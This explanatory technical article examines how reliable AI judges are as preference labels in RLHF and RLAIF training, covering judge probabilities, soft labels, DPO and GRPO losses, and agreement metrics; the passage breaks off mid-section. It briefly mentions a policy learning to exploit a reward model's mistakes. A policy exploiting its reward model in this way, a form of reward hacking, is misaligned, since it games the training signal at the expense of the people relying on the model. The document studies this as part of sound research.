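# How reliable AI judges are as preference signals in training

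## How an AI judge produces a preference label

Developers usually build a large language model in two broad stages. Pretraining fits it to a huge body of text, and post-training then changes how it answers people. Much of post-training relies on comparisons, in which a person or a model picks the better of two answers to the same request. Paid annotators make these choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), while a second language model makes them in AI feedback, or RLAIF. The name RLAIF comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI. Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its low price. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, puts one human preference at a dollar or more and one AI preference at under a cent.

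An *AI judge* compares answers from the model being trained, called the *policy*, and its choice becomes a *preference label*. A label helps only if it carries information about which answer is really better, and a judge that is right half the time provides none. This raises the questions of how often labels are nearly uninformative, how a developer could tell, and how training on such labels affects the policy.

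### One pair through the pipeline

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" The policy picks each word partly at random, so two runs give different responses. Response A explains in two sentences that starch recrystallises fastest just above freezing, and recommends the freezer. Response B explains the same cause at greater length, adds that toasting partly reverses it, and also blames dry fridge air, which is doubtful. Sensible people would disagree about which is better, because A is more concise but B covers more. Because both responses come from the current policy, they are a *policy-generated pair*.

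The judge receives the prompt, both responses and some instructions. Its output must yield a label and ideally also a *judge probability*, the probability the judge gives to response A being better. Several methods can produce this probability.

The classic way reads it off the judge's next word. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every candidate token a probability. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ended their judge's prompt with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=" and looked at the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ of the tokens "1" and "2". A softmax turns these into a probability for whichever response came first:

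$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}$$

If A comes first, with $\ell_1=-0.50$ and $\ell_2=-1.00$, then $p$ is 0.62. The softmax ignores the roughly 3 percent of probability that went to other tokens. This value gives more information than a bare verdict of "1", and the extra information seems useful. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared taking the judge's most likely token with taking the probability-weighted average of all its options. On two fixed sets of human-labelled pairs, the average matched the human label more often in 92 of 120 cases.

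A developer who can't see token probabilities can estimate the judge probability by asking the same question many times, with some randomness in the judge's output, and counting the verdicts. If 11 of 20 favour A, the estimate is 0.55. With 20 verdicts near an even split, the standard error is about 0.11, so 0.55 is hard to tell apart from 0.7. Pipelines often keep only the majority verdict, so a 4 to 2 vote produces the same label as a 6 to 0 vote. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that judges answers to open-ended questions by vote. Six votes raised its score on RewardBench, a fixed benchmark of labelled pairs, from 87.0 to 89.6.

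The judge can also state its confidence as a figure ("70 percent sure") or a phrase. This statement is generated text, so it need not match the token probabilities or how often the judge gives the same verdict when asked again. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) describes a fact-checking case in which a panel of three judges rejected, with a mean confidence of 0.96, the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, although the evidence they were given both supported and contradicted it.

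A graded verdict measures how much better the judge finds one response than the other, not how confident the judge is. The prompt in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tells the judge to write its own answer first and then choose from a scale that starts at "significantly better" for one side. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes five levels from strongly disfavored to strongly favored, which the pipeline maps onto a scale from 0 to 1. A 0.6 on such a scale could come from a judge that is certain A is slightly better, or from one that has no idea whether A is much better or much worse.

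### When the judge reasons first

Everything above gets harder when the judge writes out its reasoning before it answers. Lambert says current judges usually do this, whereas with earlier models one could check whether the token A or B had the higher probability. Lee and colleagues already tried a version of this approach. They had the judge write a rationale, pasted it back into the prompt, and then read the token probabilities.

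The problem is that by then the decision has already happened. Suppose the judge writes that A is accurate and to the point while B makes a doubtful claim about dry air. The next token will be "1" with probability close to 1. Had the text praised B's coverage instead, the next token would have been "2", with the same near-certainty. If $r$ stands for a piece of reasoning the judge might write, then

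$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{A wins}\mid r)$$

and a single run reveals only the last factor, for the one $r$ it happened to produce. The doubt is all in $P(r)$.

Judges tend to concentrate their probability on one verdict when they reason first. Wang and colleagues put the verdict options on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely GPT-4o spread its probability when it ranked the pairs in RewardBench. The average standard deviation was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, it fell only from 0.318 to 0.215. Xu found a more extreme case in 279 verdicts from a judge that had to fill in a reasoning field before its verdict field. The median probability of the verdict token was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. Those verdicts were on factual claims rather than preferences between responses, but the mechanism should be the same for preferences.

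The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that rewards based on the judge's preference logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities) saturated during training, so responses earned near-maximal reward for marginal quality differences or none at all. A single token probability is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty for a judge that reasons before its verdict. The obvious replacement is to collect repeated verdicts, each with fresh reasoning, but this multiplies the compute needed.

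### Order-averaging, hard and soft labels, and the uncertain band

The 0.62 for response A came from a prompt that put A first. Judges often lean towards one position, so the standard precaution is to ask again with the responses swapped. Now "2" stands for A. If the log-probabilities are $-0.60$ for "1" and $-0.84$ for "2", A gets 0.44. The *order-averaged probability* is the mean of the two:

$$\bar p_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.62 + 0.44) = 0.53$$

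In both orders, the judge preferred whichever response came first. If the pipeline had run only one comparison, the order of the responses would have determined the preference label.

Lee and colleagues averaged in this way. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses a simpler variant in which the judge must name a winner in each order, and a pair is a tie only when the two verdicts conflict, as they would for the bread pair. Storing only the average hides how strongly position affected the judge. A judge that gave A 0.97 in first position and 0.09 in second would also average 0.53, despite responding almost entirely to position.

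The next choice is what to pass on to training. A *hard label* names only the winner, so the bread pair becomes "A beats B", or [1, 0]. A *soft label* keeps the probability as the target, [0.53, 0.47]. Lee and colleagues used soft labels to train a reward model, a separate network that scores single responses. Their loss was the cross-entropy, which for one pair is

$$-\bar p_A \log q_A - (1-\bar p_A)\log(1-q_A)$$

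where $q_A$ is the reward model's own probability that A is better. With the soft label, this loss is lowest at $q_A = 0.53$, and the reward model learns that the two responses are about equal. With the hard label only $-\log q_A$ remains, which keeps falling all the way to $q_A = 1$. Taken by itself, the hard label presents a near-tie as a certainty.

An analyst counts such near-ties by choosing an *uncertain band*, an interval of order-averaged probabilities around 0.5. No standard width exists, so the analyst chooses the edges; the worked examples here use 0.4 to 0.6. A pair at 0.58 is uncertain under that band but decided under one of 0.45 to 0.55. The extraction method matters just as much. The bread pair has an order-averaged token probability of 0.53, which is inside the band. It would fall far outside if the judge reasoned once in each order, happened to favour A both times, and gave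 the verdict token a probability of 0.999. A statement like "30 percent of labels are uncertain" therefore means little unless the band and the method are also reported.

The band also measures only the doubt that the judge reports. A judge can report 0.9 on a kind of pair it gets right only half the time, so the band misses labels that are no better than chance. Conversely, a judge can report about 0.55 on pairs it nearly always gets right.

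### What training does with the label

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy straight from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, derive it from the Bradley-Terry model. That model gives each response a hidden reward and makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the difference in rewards. The older route estimates those rewards with a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it. DPO skips the reward model by expressing the reward through the policy's own probabilities, and minimises

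$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response labelled the winner, and $y_l$ the one labelled the loser. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, writes response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the policy's starting point. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to that reference, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the policy raises the winner's probability, relative to the reference,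 by more than it raises the loser's.

This formula does not include the judge's probability. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so the bracket inside $\sigma$ is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$. Every pair also has the same weight in the update, whether the judge's probability was 0.53, as for the bread pair, or 0.99. If the probability for the bread pair had been just below 0.5, its update would have pointed in the opposite direction.

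Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works from a group of responses to one prompt instead of a pair. The policy samples $G$ responses, each gets a reward $r_i$, and the update makes responses above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) calls GRPO and its variants a standard component of post-training, with rewards from a checking program, an AI judge or a reward model. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) gives the usual formula for the advantage, the number that scales each response's update:

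$$a_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s+\delta}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards, $s$ their standard deviation, and $\delta$ a tiny constant that keeps the denominator above zero. If every response gets the same reward, all advantages are zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation lets a judge's faint preference affect training as much as a strong one. If A and B form a group of two with rewards of 0.53 and 0.47, the mean is 0.50, the standard deviation is 0.03, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Rewards of 0.99 and 0.01 give the same advantages. In larger groups too, shrinking every gap by the same factor barely changes the advantages. Only exact ties have no effect. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It would give the bread pair advantages of only ±0.03.

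Pairwise verdicts must be converted into numerical rewards before GRPO can use them. A baseline in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compares every response with every other response to the same prompt and uses each one's win rate as its reward. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, which *IRPM* (2026) aims to avoid. Eight responses make 28 pairs, or 56 judge calls if each pair is judged in both orders. Reflection instead had the judge compare each of Beam's responses with one fixed *anchor* response per prompt, which takes eight calls for a group of eight. It also kept the anchor in the same position for all responses to a prompt, so that any bonus for position would cancel when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The cancellation is exact only if position adds the same amount to every score, which isn't guaranteed on a five-level scale with a fixed minimum and maximum. Scoring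 each response separately worked worse for Reflection because the scores clustered in about a quarter of the reward range.

### Stored pairs and fresh pairs

Basic DPO is *offline*. Someone collects response pairs once, a judge labels them, and training reuses the stored set. The responses can come from anywhere, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) points out that the models that wrote them need not include the reference model in the loss. Lambert cites two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, that were trained on preferred responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and rejected responses from one with 0.6 billion.

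In *online* training, the current policy keeps writing new responses for the judge to label. GRPO normally works this way, as do online versions of DPO. Fresh pairs keep the labels relevant to what the policy now writes. Lee and colleagues warned that a reward model trained on an early policy's responses goes stale as the policy moves away from them. But fresh pairs also change the judge's task, because two samples from one policy share the same knowledge and habits and will often differ as little as A and B do. Most judges would probably pick correctly between A and an answer from a model a fiftieth the size, but that would be little evidence of how well they would do on A against B.

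## How much a preference label is worth in theory

Suppose one response in a pair really is better, and the judge names the wrong one with probability $e$. If the responses come in random order, either could be the winner with equal probability before the judge answers, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. After the judge answers, there is still a chance $e$ that the label is wrong. The uncertainty left over is the binary entropy

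$$H(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

so the label carries $1-H(e)$ bits about the true winner, from a whole bit at $e=0$ down to none at $e=0.5$.

Bits are awkward for planning a dataset, because training pools many labels. Say a developer wants to learn whether some trait, such as ending with practical advice, makes responses better. Each pair scores +1 if the response with the trait wins and −1 if it loses, and the average under perfect labels is $\mu$. If the judge flips each result with probability $e$, the average becomes

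$$(1-e)\mu - e\mu = (1-2e)\mu$$

The standard deviation of a single score stays close to 1 as long as $\mu$ is small. To recover $\mu$, the developer divides the average score by $1-2e$, which multiplies its random error by $1/(1-2e)$. Averaging $n$ labels reduces that error only by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so matching the precision of perfect labels takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels.

| Error rate $e$ | Information per label | Labels needed, relative to perfect ones |
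|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.531 bits | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 0.278 bits | 2.8 times |
| 0.4 | 0.029 bits | 25 times |

The information in a preference label falls much faster than the judge's accuracy. A judge that is right 60 percent of the time is two thirds as accurate as one that is right 90 percent of the time, but its labels carry about a twentieth as much information.

The same factor, $1/(1-2e)^2$, appears in proofs about DPO. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) studied a version of DPO that corrects for randomly flipped labels. For a simplified policy, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, they showed that about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs are enough to reach a given quality. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) asked how many flips training can tolerate before the model stops ranking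 new pairs correctly. With $N$ pairs, their guarantee holds for flip rates up to $\tfrac12$ minus a term of order $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, so the number of pairs needed for this guarantee also grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$. Their proof covers prompts that fall into two well-separated clusters and have one-token answers, a far easier problem than choosing between longer answers, such as two explanations of stale bread.

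### A thousand pairs

A judge's error rate varies across pairs. Suppose 400 of 1,000 pairs fall in the uncertain band, and the judge is right on 55 percent of those and 85 percent of the other 600. It gets 220 plus 510 pairs right, for an overall accuracy of 73 percent.

Multiplying the number of labels by the squared margin, $(2\times\text{accuracy}-1)^2$, gives the equivalent number of perfect labels. The squared margin equals $(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the error rate. The 400 labels in the band are 55 percent accurate, so they are equivalent to $400\times0.10^2=4$ perfect labels. The other 600 are 85 percent accurate, so they are equivalent to $600\times0.70^2=294$. The band therefore contains 40 percent of the labels but provides about 1.3 percent of the signal, or 1.2 percent measured in bits.

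Training gets the full 298 only if it weights each pair by its margin. Write $a_i$ for the margin $1-2e_i$ of pair $i$ and $w_i$ for the weight it gets. The equivalent number of perfect labels is then

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With equal weights, this comes to $460^2/1000$, or about 212. Discarding the band gives 294. Keeping it at full weight is therefore worse than discarding it, because it adds much more noise than signal.

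This arithmetic makes the big assumption that every pair bears on the same question. If the only pairs that trade brevity against coverage are in the band, dropping the band removes all the dataset's evidence about that trade-off, however weak. Only training experiments can show which effect is larger in practice.

### What a soft label changes

Soft labels come close to the ideal weighting. Let $m$ be the *reward margin*, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss when A is treated as the winner. Let $\ell(m)$ be the soft-label cross-entropy for a pair where the judge's probability for A is $p$, with $\sigma(m)$ replacing the reward model's probability $q_A$.

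The derivative of $\log\sigma(m)$ is $1-\sigma(m)$, and that of $\log(1-\sigma(m))$ is $-\sigma(m)$. Hence

$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = -p\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)+(1-p)\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(m)-p$$

At the start of training, the margin $m$ is 0 and $\sigma(m)=0.5$. For a pair with $p=0.55$, the gradient pushing the margin up has size 0.05. A hard label sets $p$ to 1, which makes the gradient 0.5. The gradient from the soft label reaches zero at $m=0.20$, where $\sigma(m)=0.55$, but the gradient from the hard label only shrinks as the margin grows and never reaches zero.

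Soft labels don't make a pair more reliable, since the judge still has a 45 percent chance of favouring the worse response. If every pair in the batch had $p=0.55$, soft labels would shrink all the pushes tenfold, and a higher learning rate would undo that. The gain comes from mixed batches, where soft labels shift weight towards the confident pairs. At $m=0$ the push is $p-0.5$, which is half of $2p-1$. So if the judge's probabilities match its accuracy, pairs at 0.55 get a push of 0.05 and pairs at 0.85 get 0.35, the same ratio as in the weighting that made the 1,000 labels worth 298. If the judge reports 0.95 on pairs it gets right 55 percent of the time, those pairs get more weight than the ones it gets right 85 percent of the time.

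Human labels usually come without a probability, so developers soften them by hand, moving a fraction $\alpha$ of the target to the losing response. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) analysed this as a trade-off between bias and variance in the gradient. At $\alpha=0$ the gradient is right on average but depends heavily on which label was drawn, and by $\alpha=0.5$ it no longer depends on the label at all. If $q$ is the true probability that an annotator prefers A, the squared error is smallest at $\alpha=2q(1-q)$, which is 0.255 for $q=0.85$ and 0.495 for $q=0.55$.

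The paper's own method estimates $\alpha$ from how often labels contradict the model's predictions at each level of confidence. Even with unlimited data, smoothing pulls predictions towards 0.5, so a pair with $q=0.85$ settles at a predicted probability of 0.745. Disagreement between annotators already moves the average label towards 0.5, and smoothing moves it further. A judge probability is an average over possible verdicts, so training can use it directly as the target, without smoothing.

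### One flip rate for every pair

Two well-known variants of DPO need no judge probability, only a guess $\varepsilon$ at how often labels are wrong. Write $\mathcal L$ for the ordinary DPO loss with the label as given, and $\mathcal L'$ for the loss with the label reversed. Label-smoothed DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023 as "conservative DPO", minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L+\varepsilon\,\mathcal L'$$

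This is the soft-label loss with the same $p=1-\varepsilon$ for every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues pointed out that its average over random flips differs from the loss on clean labels. Their noise-corrected loss subtracts the reversed term instead:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L-\varepsilon\,\mathcal L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over label flips, the corrected loss equals the clean loss. The label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, so the $\mathcal L'$ terms cancel. This leaves the clean loss multiplied by $[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2]/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which equals 1.

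The correction strengthens the push from every label, including flipped labels, which push in the wrong direction. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, each label pushes with 0.83 at the start instead of 0.5. The corrected loss on any single pair also has no minimum, since it keeps falling as $m$ grows. If a large model can fit each pair separately, training could keep increasing $m$ indefinitely.

Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large complete film reviews, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped 40 percent of the training labels. After 1,000 steps, plain DPO reached a mean reward of 0.88 and label-smoothed DPO reached 0.83. The corrected loss reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. But the test suited the corrected loss, because the team flipped labels without regard to content and kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, which excluded near-ties.

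Developers can use ready-made versions of both losses. In TRL, a popular open-source training library, the user selects the corrected loss and sets one flip probability below 0.5, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the same setting for the smoothed loss.

A constant rate is a poor description of a judge that struggles mainly with close pairs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call the assumption "ungrounded" and give each pair its own flip probability $\varepsilon_i$. Their loss is

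$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon_i\,(1-\sigma(m))\big]$$

where $m$ is now the margin in favour of the labelled response. The push falls to zero at $\varepsilon_i=0.5$ and reverses above it. They estimate $\varepsilon_i$ from the lengths of the responses, from how probable the policy finds them, and from the policy's own reward margin. This is somewhat circular. Their proof that the estimate converges assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences.

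The table shows how the losses treat the 1,000 pairs at the start of training. The overall error rate is 27 percent, so the two constant-rate losses use $\varepsilon=0.27$. The last two rows assume we know the right value for each pair.

| Loss | Push, 55 percent pairs | Push, 85 percent pairs | Where the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with hard labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | never |
| Label-smoothed DPO | 0.23 | 0.23 | $\sigma(m)=0.73$ |
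| Noise-corrected DPO | 1.09 | 1.09 | never |
| Soft-label DPO | 0.05 | 0.35 | $\sigma(m)=0.55$ or $0.85$ |
| Pair-specific flip rate | 0.05 | 0.35 | never |

The constant-rate losses don't change the relative weights at the start, so the dataset is still worth only 212 perfect labels. The corrected loss is also unbiased only for the mixture as a whole. Clean labels would give an average target of 1, but the corrected loss overcorrects the 85 percent pairs to 1.26 and undercorrects the 55 percent pairs to 0.61.

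### True ties and ignorant judges

Soft-label DPO and the pair-specific flip rate produce identical updates at the start of training but different ones later, because they represent different kinds of uncertainty. A soft label of 0.55 means the two responses are nearly equal, so training stops once there is a small margin between them. With a flip rate of 0.45, the label itself is unreliable, and training keeps pushing weakly toward the response it favors.

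The right interpretation depends on the pair. The two bread answers discussed earlier are close to a true tie. If one of two answers about a drug dose is wrong by a factor of ten, a judge without information about the drug might still report 0.53, the same as for the bread pair. On the drug pair, a soft label trains the policy to treat a safe dose and a dangerous one as about equally good. The flip-rate loss avoids that target, but it trains the policy toward the wrong answer almost half the time. A better-informed judge would solve the problem. On the bread pair, no judge could do much better than 0.53, but this hardly matters because choosing the "wrong" answer does almost no harm.

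*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this loss by measuring *regret*, the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response that an estimated reward function would choose. The paper also defines a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the smoothing fraction) that is larger when the best response rarely has a win probability near one half. Up to a constant, regret is at most the squared error of the estimated rewards raised to the power $1/(3-2\alpha)$. Ignoring the constant, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 at $\alpha=0$, about 0.03 at $\alpha=0.5$, and 0.001 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. If near-ties are rare, even a rough reward estimate is usually enough to pick the right response.

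### Why a near-tie can still be informative

Statistics seems to contradict all this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the comparison that teaches most about a reward difference is a near-tie.

Let $\Delta$ be the true reward of A minus that of B, so that A wins with probability $p=\sigma(\Delta)$, and let $y$ be 1 if A wins and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of one label is $y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $y-p$. *Fisher information*, which sets how precisely labels can pin down $\Delta$, is the variance of that derivative:

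$$I(\Delta) = p(1-p)$$

The information one label gives about $\Delta$, A's lead over B, is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that A wins. It peaks at 0.25 for a tie and falls to 0.0475 at $p=0.95$. When A nearly always wins, another win does little to distinguish a large lead from a very large one. Near a tie, A's share of wins changes fastest with $\Delta$.

Both results are correct, because they answer different questions. The two measures are in fact exact complements:

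$$(2p-1)^2+4p(1-p)=1$$

Suppose 400 independent annotators compare one pair. If $p=0.55$, they can estimate $\Delta$ as 0.20 with a standard error of 0.10. If $p=0.95$, they get 2.94 with a standard error of 0.23. The estimate for the near-tie is more than twice as precise but barely shows which response is better, whereas at $p=0.95$ a handful of labels would have been enough to show that.

So Fisher information is the right measure for estimating the size of a reward difference, and the squared margin is the right one for identifying the winner. But Fisher information applies here only if the 400 annotators disagree because the responses are close, at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts. A judge that guesses on the drug question would split its verdicts evenly whether $\Delta$ were 0.1 or 10, so those verdicts would carry no information about $\Delta$.

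Random flips at rate $e$ reduce the information in a genuine near-tie from 0.25 to $0.25(1-2e)^2$. In the bound from Chowdhury and colleagues, the number of pairs required grows with both $1/(1-2e)^2$ and $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the slope of the sigmoid. That slope is $p(1-p)$, so very lopsided pairs also weaken the guarantee.

When training a reward model, a near-tie is informative only if the two responses also differ in their features. Liu and colleagues note that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it to Bradley-Terry labels is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. If $d$ is that vector of differences, one pair contributes information $p(1-p)\,dd^\top$ about the weights. Two near-copies provide almost no information because their $d$ is close to zero, even though $p(1-p)$ is near its maximum. The useful near-ties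 are pairs like the bread answers, which differ a lot in ways that balance out. Many pairs sampled from one policy may be near-copies instead.

### Where to spend labels

The choice of question also decides which pairs deserve a label. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, work on leaderboards, where people compare answers from different models and a fixed budget pays for a limited number of labels. They proved that, to make the total variance of the final scores as small as possible, the probability of labelling a pair should be proportional to

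$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}(JVJ^\top)}{c}}$$

within set limits. $V$ is the variance of the outcome, which for a simple win or loss comes down to $p(1-p)$, and $c$ is the cost of the label. $J$ is how strongly the score being estimated responds to a change in $p$.

If the score is a model's average win rate, $J$ is the same for every pair, and labels should go mostly to near-ties. A pair at $p=0.5$ should get 2.3 times as many labels as one at $p=0.95$. If the score is in log-odds, as in the Bradley-Terry model, $J$ is proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]$, because log-odds change very quickly when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The pair at 0.95 should then get 2.3 times as many labels as the pair at 0.5, because each of its labels is less informative about log-odds and more are needed to reduce the error.

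So labelling the uncertain pairs isn't always the best plan, even in the statistics of ranking, and estimating win rates or log-odds is different from training a policy to write better answers. In simulations, the optimal plan lowered the error only modestly compared with random labelling, by about 8 percent for win rates and 4 percent for log-odds, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

### Noise and bias

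All the formulas so far treat errors as independent, like separate coin flips. Such errors are *noise*, and asking the judge again or collecting more pairs averages them out. Errors that recur in the same direction are *bias*, and collecting more labels only makes the training signal more consistently wrong.

If the judge gives the longer response a probability of 0.55 in each of the 400 uncertain pairs, and longer responses are better in 55 percent of them, its accuracy is the same as before. With hard labels, though, all 400 pushes of 0.5 now favour length, for a total of 200. If the judge's errors were random, the pushes for and against length would largely cancel, leaving a total of around 10 in one direction or the other. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't distinguish a judge that errs at random from one that trains the policy to write needlessly long responses.

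Soft labels would cut the total push from 200 to 20 because this judge has low confidence. They would help little with a judge that gives longer responses a probability of 0.95. The flip-rate losses don't solve the problem either. Even the pair-specific version from Xu and colleagues uses only the two responses' average length and the absolute difference in length, so it can learn that labels are less reliable when lengths differ a lot, but it can't represent a judge's preference for the longer response.

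### When accurate rewards barely differ

Even a judge that never errs can be a slow teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reinforcement learning in which a reward model scores the policy's responses. The accuracy of such a model depends only on how it ranks responses. The speed of training also depends on the *reward variance*, meaning how far apart the scores are for responses the policy is likely to write. For two independent responses $y$ and $y'$ to one prompt,

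$$\operatorname{Var}[r] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

so the variance is low exactly when policy-generated pairs tend to get nearly equal scores.

Razin and colleagues proved that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power $-1/3$. If typical scores within a pair change from 0.85 and 0.15 to 0.53 and 0.47, the variance drops by a factor of 136, and this lower limit on training time rises about fivefold. They also proved, for a simplified policy, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost entirely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model works because it gives one good response a very high score, even though it ranks nearly everything else wrongly.

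To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. One version of that reward kept every ranking intact but moved the scores closer together, so it had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111. Training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the policy's own pairs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Across these runs, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's pairs. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so the negative correlation is little evidence that higher accuracy slows training.

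Accuracy still matters, especially later in training. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall as the policy learned to exploit the model's mistakes. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the early gain better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which should remove much of this slowdown when scores are close together but correct. But the division magnifies judge noise by the same factor. If the true quality gap within a group is 0.01 on the judge's scale and the judge's random error is 0.05, the policy trains on advantages that are mostly noise, scaled up to the usual size.

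## How often judges agree with labelled winners

All of this theory assumes that the judge's error rate is known. To estimate it, researchers take a fixed set of response pairs, each with a *labelled winner* chosen by a person, a rule or a stronger model, and measure how often the judge picks that winner. This share is the judge's *agreement* with the labels. The same verdicts can produce quite different agreement figures.

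### What moves the number

Agreement rates vary partly because papers count ties differently. Suppose a judge looks at 100 pairs, picks the labelled winner in 60, picks the other response in 20 and declares 20 ties. Its agreement is 60 percent if ties count as errors, 70 percent if each counts as half an agreement, and 75 percent if ties are dropped. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on AI emotional support, compared three judges. Any two of them gave the same label in 66 to 76 percent of comparisons when a tie counted as a label, and in 82 to 91 percent when ties were excluded. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which human annotators agreed with each other about 63 percent of the time with ties and 81 percent without.

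Judging each pair in both orders also changes the result. A judge that chooses almost entirely by position is right about half the time when it sees each pair in only one order, but the average of its probabilities over both orders can still slightly favour the better response.

Some matches are luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their overall mix of labels but assigned them at random:

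$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If the labelled winner comes first in half the pairs, $p_e$ is 0.5 and $\kappa = 2p_o-1$, so 65 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.30. If the labels are also correct, this kappa equals the margin used earlier to calculate the value of 1,000 labels.

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, matters most when one label dominates. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, tested a small model that chooses between answers by comparing embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text. On HaluEval, a benchmark for spotting made-up content, the model gave the same answer to every item. It matched 58.1 percent of the labels because that share of the items had that label, but its kappa was zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger judge, had 84.9 percent raw agreement on MT-Bench, a set of answers to multi-turn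 questions, but a kappa of only 0.511. With balanced labels, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

Kappa is also undefined when both raters give every item the same label, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) checked whether this mattered by leaving out four questions with nearly constant labels, and GPT-5.4's kappa against an expert majority fell only from 0.715 to 0.705.

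Agreement can depend heavily on which pairs the judge is given. Nandakishore found that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B picked the labelled winner in 86.8 percent of pairs on RewardBench but only 61.5 percent on the harder JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise the objectively correct answer. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 77.8 and 61.1 percent, so the gap between the two models was 9 points on RewardBench and 0.4 points on JudgeBench.

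### When the labels are wrong

Labels contain mistakes as well. Let $q$ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the truly better response, and $r$ the share on which the label does. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, agreement is

$$A = qr+(1-q)(1-r)$$

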